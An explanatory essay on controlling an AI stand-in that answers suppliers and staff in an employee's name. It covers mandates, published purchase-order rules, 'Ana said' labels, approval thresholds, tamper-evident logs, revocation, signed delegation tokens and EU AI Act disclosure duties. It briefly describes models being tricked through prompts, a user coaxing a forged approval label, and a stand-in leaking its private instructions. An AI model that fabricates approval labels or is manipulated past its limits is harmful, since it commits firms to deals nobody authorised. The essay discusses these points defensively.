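The €10,000 cap on Ana Brandt's stand-in barely protected her firm, because the supplier did not know about it. A few ordinary controls would have protected the firm much better, but a firm has to set up most of them before anyone uses the stand-in.

### What the firm permits

The firm should start with a written mandate that sets out what the stand-in may do in the firm's name. Such a mandate would settle most arguments about a human agent's actual authority. When the stand-in is software, the mandate is instead evidence of what the firm meant to allow, which matters when the firm argues with its vendor or staff about who made the mistake.

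A money limit alone is not enough. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail website, and asks whether the instruction carries unstated limits on how the agent may do it. Ana's firm left a similar gap, because its cap covered only orders and the message to Tomas was about a cancellation. A mandate should list the subjects the stand-in may deal with as well as the amounts it may commit. It also needs a monthly limit, because four orders of €9,500 could each fall under the cap and together total €38,000.

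The easiest way to turn the mandate into settings is to type its limits into the prompt, the private instructions the model receives before a conversation. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider prompts too unreliable to use alone, because a model can misread vague wording and an attacker can trick it. They propose using ordinary software to control what an AI agent can access, for example by letting it read a folder but not change it. A language model could draft those rules from plain English for a person to check. However, access rules suit files and accounts better than open-ended tasks such as talking to a supplier.

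A private prompt can stop a stand-in from accepting a deal, but it can't undo the deal afterward. Once the stand-in has sent the acceptance, the supplier's rights depend on what the supplier knew or should have known, and it could not see the prompt. If the stand-in had leaked its instructions into the chat, the supplier would have known about the cap, and Ana's firm would have been better off.

### What outsiders know

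The firm can keep the stand-in's apparent authority within the limits it sets by publishing those limits in its supplier contracts and at the top of the chat window.

The most useful sentence to publish is probably "Only a numbered purchase order commits us." The ordering system can withhold a number from any order above €10,000, whatever the stand-in has written. Suppliers who know the rule will wait for the number before starting work.

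Publishing a rule doesn't work if the firm ignores it. If the firm pays for three orders in a row without purchase-order numbers, the supplier can argue that the firm has dropped the requirement. If the firm also publishes the exact threshold, a supplier who would rather avoid Ana may quote €9,900. The firm can prevent this by publishing the purchase-order rule but not the threshold.

Staff also need to know the limits. The managers and workers in Hu and colleagues' workshops wanted clear boundaries on what a clone could do, so that trust in it could grow gradually.

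### "Ana said" and "Ana's AI suggests"

Two labels would have helped Tomas recognise a real order. "Ana said" should appear only on text she has approved, and "Ana's AI suggests" on everything else. In a dispute, the label would be evidence of whether an employee reasonably believed the firm wanted him to act.

In the earlier example, Ana had approved only 10 of the 100 messages that sounded like instructions. If employees followed the labels and one label in 50 was wrong, they would carry out about two orders she never gave and would rarely miss a real one. That is a far better result than they got from general suspicion.

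The model must not be able to write the label, or a persistent user could get the stand-in to type "Ana said yes". Separate software should add "Ana said" only when it finds a record of her approval, and should link to that record. Labels also disappear when people summarise. Tomas might tell a colleague that "Ana wants this cancelled", and the colleague could not tell that it began as a suggestion.

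### When a person has to decide

Above a threshold, the stand-in should refer the matter to Ana and tell the supplier that the firm has not agreed to anything yet. If Ana approves it, she has made the decision, so the firm no longer has to argue about what software can do in its name.

A low threshold can undermine approval as a safeguard. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without checking them properly. If Ana gets 60 requests a day, she may click "approve" on a €38,000 order while talking on the phone. The firm would probably still have to honour the order, because she had the power to approve it and appeared to use that power.

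The threshold should take account of how hard a mistake would be to reverse. It may be safer to let the stand-in order €9,000 of standard bolts than to let it promise to buy from nobody else for a year, even if the promise costs nothing. Mark Thomas, the executive whose twin has to escalate larger decisions, is more cautious and told IT Brew that such twins are not yet ready to deal directly with clients and employees.

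### Logs

After something goes wrong, the parties will disagree about what the stand-in wrote and what the other side knew. A useful log contains the whole conversation, any approval, and the versions of the model, prompt and published limits in use at the time. Without the old prompt, the firm might not be able to show the vendor that it had set a cap.

The other side may suspect the firm of editing its log. The firm can store with each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that the codes no longer match if someone later changes an entry. More simply, it can email each supplier a copy of the conversation when it ends. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST still sought advice on tamper-proof logging and on how to trace an AI agent's action back to a person's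 permission.

A log can also hurt a firm whose managers read it and do nothing about breaches of the cap. But if nobody reads the log, errors continue. A random sample often misses rare errors. If ten of 2,000 answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. It makes more sense to read the answers about money and contracts first.

### Correcting errors and switching off

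A quick correction limits how long people can reasonably rely on a wrong answer. If Ana's firm discovers on Monday that the stand-in has been quoting the wrong payment terms, it should use the log to find every supplier who received them and write to each one. Fixing the software is not enough. The Hamm clinic's keyword filter, for example, could not have corrected the false answer for a patient who had already read it.

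In most American states, firms can also agree in advance on a way to catch mistakes. Under UETA, the model law on electronic contracts, a party that follows the agreed procedure may be able to avoid an error that the other party would have caught by following it too. Suppose the firm and its supplier agree to compare every order with a parts list, and the stand-in orders 380 pumps instead of 38. If the firm followed the procedure and the supplier didn't, the firm may be able to avoid the mistaken order.

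Revocation is the last control, and it determines how long the stand-in can keep creating obligations. The firm has to switch the system off and tell people that its authority has ended. Somebody must be able to do this at any time, including weekends, and Ana should be one of the people who can, since the stand-in uses her name. Revocation usually fails because the firm forgets a copy, such as one that still answers in a messaging app after the firm has removed the stand-in from its website.

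### Permission that software can check

Published limits work only if people read them. South and colleagues propose attaching the limits to the AI agent in a form that other software can verify. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that already let someone give a calendar service permission to read their airline bookings, for example.

It uses three digital records called tokens. One identifies the person who is delegating. Another identifies the AI agent and can describe what it is unable to do. The third is a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the AI agent may do. It should also contain an expiry date or a way to check whether the person has revoked it, and it can include an address for logs. The person signs the delegation token cryptographically, so changing a €10,000 limit to €100,000 would make the signature invalid.

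If Ana's stand-in had to present such a token with every order, the supplier's system could compare the €38,000 with the limit and reject the order automatically. South and colleagues think this would reduce the need for apparent authority, because outsiders could confirm an AI agent's authority instead of judging by appearances. That seems right when two ordering systems deal with each other, but a salesperson using a chat window would not see the token's limits unless the software displayed them in words.

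The signer must also have the right to delegate. A token signed by Ana proves that she gave the stand-in a power, but the firm may never have allowed her to pass that power on. The supplier would need a further record from the firm showing that it had.

Payment companies have taken the idea furthest. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body working to replace passwords, announced it would develop standards for purchases by AI agents. Google contributed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and Mastercard contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent.

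AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two kinds of signed mandate. A checkout mandate gives the merchant proof that the AI agent may buy specific items, and a payment mandate gives the payment companies proof that the agent may pay for them. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign for it. If not, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs for a particular basket with its own key. Ordinary code, not a language model, then checks that the basket fits the limits.

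Suppose Ana signs a mandate that lets an AI agent buy bearings from one supplier, for up to €10,000, by Friday. The supplier's system would accept an order for €9,200 and reject one for €38,000. The rules also prohibit the agent from using the same mandate for several purchases, so it could not place four orders of €9,500. They recommend the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the task.

The signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute. *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how the related shopping standard UCP uses them, accounts for the possibility that someone may need to check them months later. AP2 does not cover how to resolve the dispute.

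None of this is settled yet. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found that two groups had independently written proposals for authorising AI agents, both named AAuth. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reported that NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses. But in November the project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as collecting comments. The proposed project also excludes systems that only look up information and answer questions, which include many stand-ins.

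### What a credential cannot show

A credential can prove that Ana allowed the stand-in to answer questions about payment terms, but not that she wanted it to answer "30 days". The same valid token would accompany the answer "60 days", even though only one of the two answers is true.

This gap is smaller for purchases, where software can compare a price with a limit. But an order can satisfy every limit and still be a poor choice. If Ana authorises "pumps under €1,000 each" and the stand-in buys 38 that don't fit the factory's pipes, the credential helps the supplier by proving that she allowed such an order.

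A credential is also weak evidence when the law requires a person to make the decision. In a case like *Pintarich*, a token allowing a stand-in to handle interest requests would not show that any official had reached a conclusion.

A payment mandate would not have protected Ana's firm against the wrong payment terms or the message to Tomas, because neither involved a checkout. The firm would still need labels and published limits.

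### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

European law now requires some of this disclosure. Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and all of them apply as of early December. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

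The EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The delay could matter for a stand-in that decides which of Ana's staff to promote, but it doesn't affect the duty to disclose that she is talking to them through AI.

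Article 50 divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. It must design the system so that people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty covers professionals as well as consumers, so it protects suppliers and Tomas. With some exceptions, the provider must also mark generated content so that software can detect it.

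A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system professionally, must label deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. Ana's firm would normally have to label a lifelike video of her that a supplier could mistake for the real person. People must be able to see or hear the label, so a hidden mark from the vendor is not enough. A text-only stand-in is not a deepfake, though the duty to disclose the AI still applies. The Commission does not treat employees who work under a firm's control as separate deployers, so Ana would not normally owe these duties herself, but a self-employed expert who regularly earns money from his double would.

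Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's summary. Calling the agent an "assistant" or putting a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* adds that the agent may have to repeat the disclosure at key stages, and that human review does not by itself remove the duty to disclose. An "Ana said" message should therefore disclose the AI, for example: "AI message. Ana Brandt approved this text at 10.14."

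The guidelines are not binding, but breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50 does not cover whether an answer commits anyone. The notice "I am an AI system acting for Ana's firm" may satisfy the disclosure rule but also strengthen the supplier's claim, since it identifies the firm as the party behind the message. It should also help protect Ana from personal liability, because it names her employer. To limit the stand-in's power to make deals, the firm has to add that limit to the notice.

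### A mandate for Ana's stand-in

A short version for Ana's firm might read:

1. This AI system answers suppliers and staff for the firm, using Ana Brandt's name with her consent. It cannot make personal promises for her.
2. It may answer questions about orders, deliveries and invoices. It may quote payment terms only from the supplier's signed contract.
3. It may request purchase orders of up to €10,000 each, and €20,000 per supplier per month. Only a numbered purchase order commits the firm.
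4. It may not cancel or change a contract, or tell staff to do so. Ana must give such instructions herself.
5. It refers everything else to Ana and tells the other person that the firm has not yet agreed.
6. "Ana said" may appear only on text she has approved. Other answers carry the label "Ana's AI suggests".
7. The firm keeps each conversation for three years, with the software version and limits then in force, and sends the other person a copy.
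8. When the firm finds a wrong answer, it writes to everyone who received it within one working day.
9. Ana or the duty manager may switch the system off at any time. This mandate ends on 31 March 2027 unless the firm renews it.

A director with power over purchasing should sign this, because Ana may have no right to delegate her own judgement. Suppliers need to see the first six points before they use the stand-in. The firm must also withdraw its old advice that suppliers ask the stand-in anything they would ask Ana. Otherwise, a supplier could fairly say that it had received conflicting messages.

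With these rules in place, the supplier with the €38,000 order would have known to wait for a number. Tomas would have known that the stand-in could not tell him to cancel a contract. The payment-terms error could still have happened if somebody had loaded the wrong contract, so the firm would need to test the stand-in's answers about payment terms.

### What the remaining errors might cost

A rough calculation can show how much checking is worth paying for. Suppose the stand-in gives 2,000 answers a month and 0.5% of them are wrong, which makes ten. Someone relies on one wrong answer in 20, and each time this causes a loss of €3,000. The expected loss is:

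2,000 × 0.005 × 0.05 × €3,000 = €1,500 a month

All four inputs are invented. Because the formula multiplies them, doubling any one doubles the result.

| Change to one input | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|
| No change | €1,500 |
| 4,000 answers instead of 2,000 | €3,000 |
| 1% wrong instead of 0.5% | €3,000 |
| People rely on one wrong answer in five | €6,000 |
| People rely on one wrong answer in 100 | €300 |
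| €12,000 per loss instead of €3,000 | €6,000 |

The reliance rate is probably the hardest input to estimate, because a firm can test its stand-in's answers but can't easily see what people do with them. Published limits and clear labels should reduce this rate, even if the model makes as many mistakes as before.

The €1,500 is an average, equal to one loss every two months. If losses occurred independently, the firm would have about a 22% chance of seeing none in the first three months, so a start without losses would prove little. Losses may also come in groups, since one outdated list of payment terms could mislead a dozen suppliers in a week. The figure covers everyone's losses, including any that fall on suppliers instead of the firm.

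Suppose checking costs €40 an hour. Checking each of the 2,000 answers for one minute would cost about €1,333 a month, nearly as much as the errors. But if 100 answers about money and contracts caused €1,200 of the expected monthly loss, checking each of those for five minutes would cost only about €333. Even if this prevented only half of that loss, it would save the firm €600 a month before the cost of checking.
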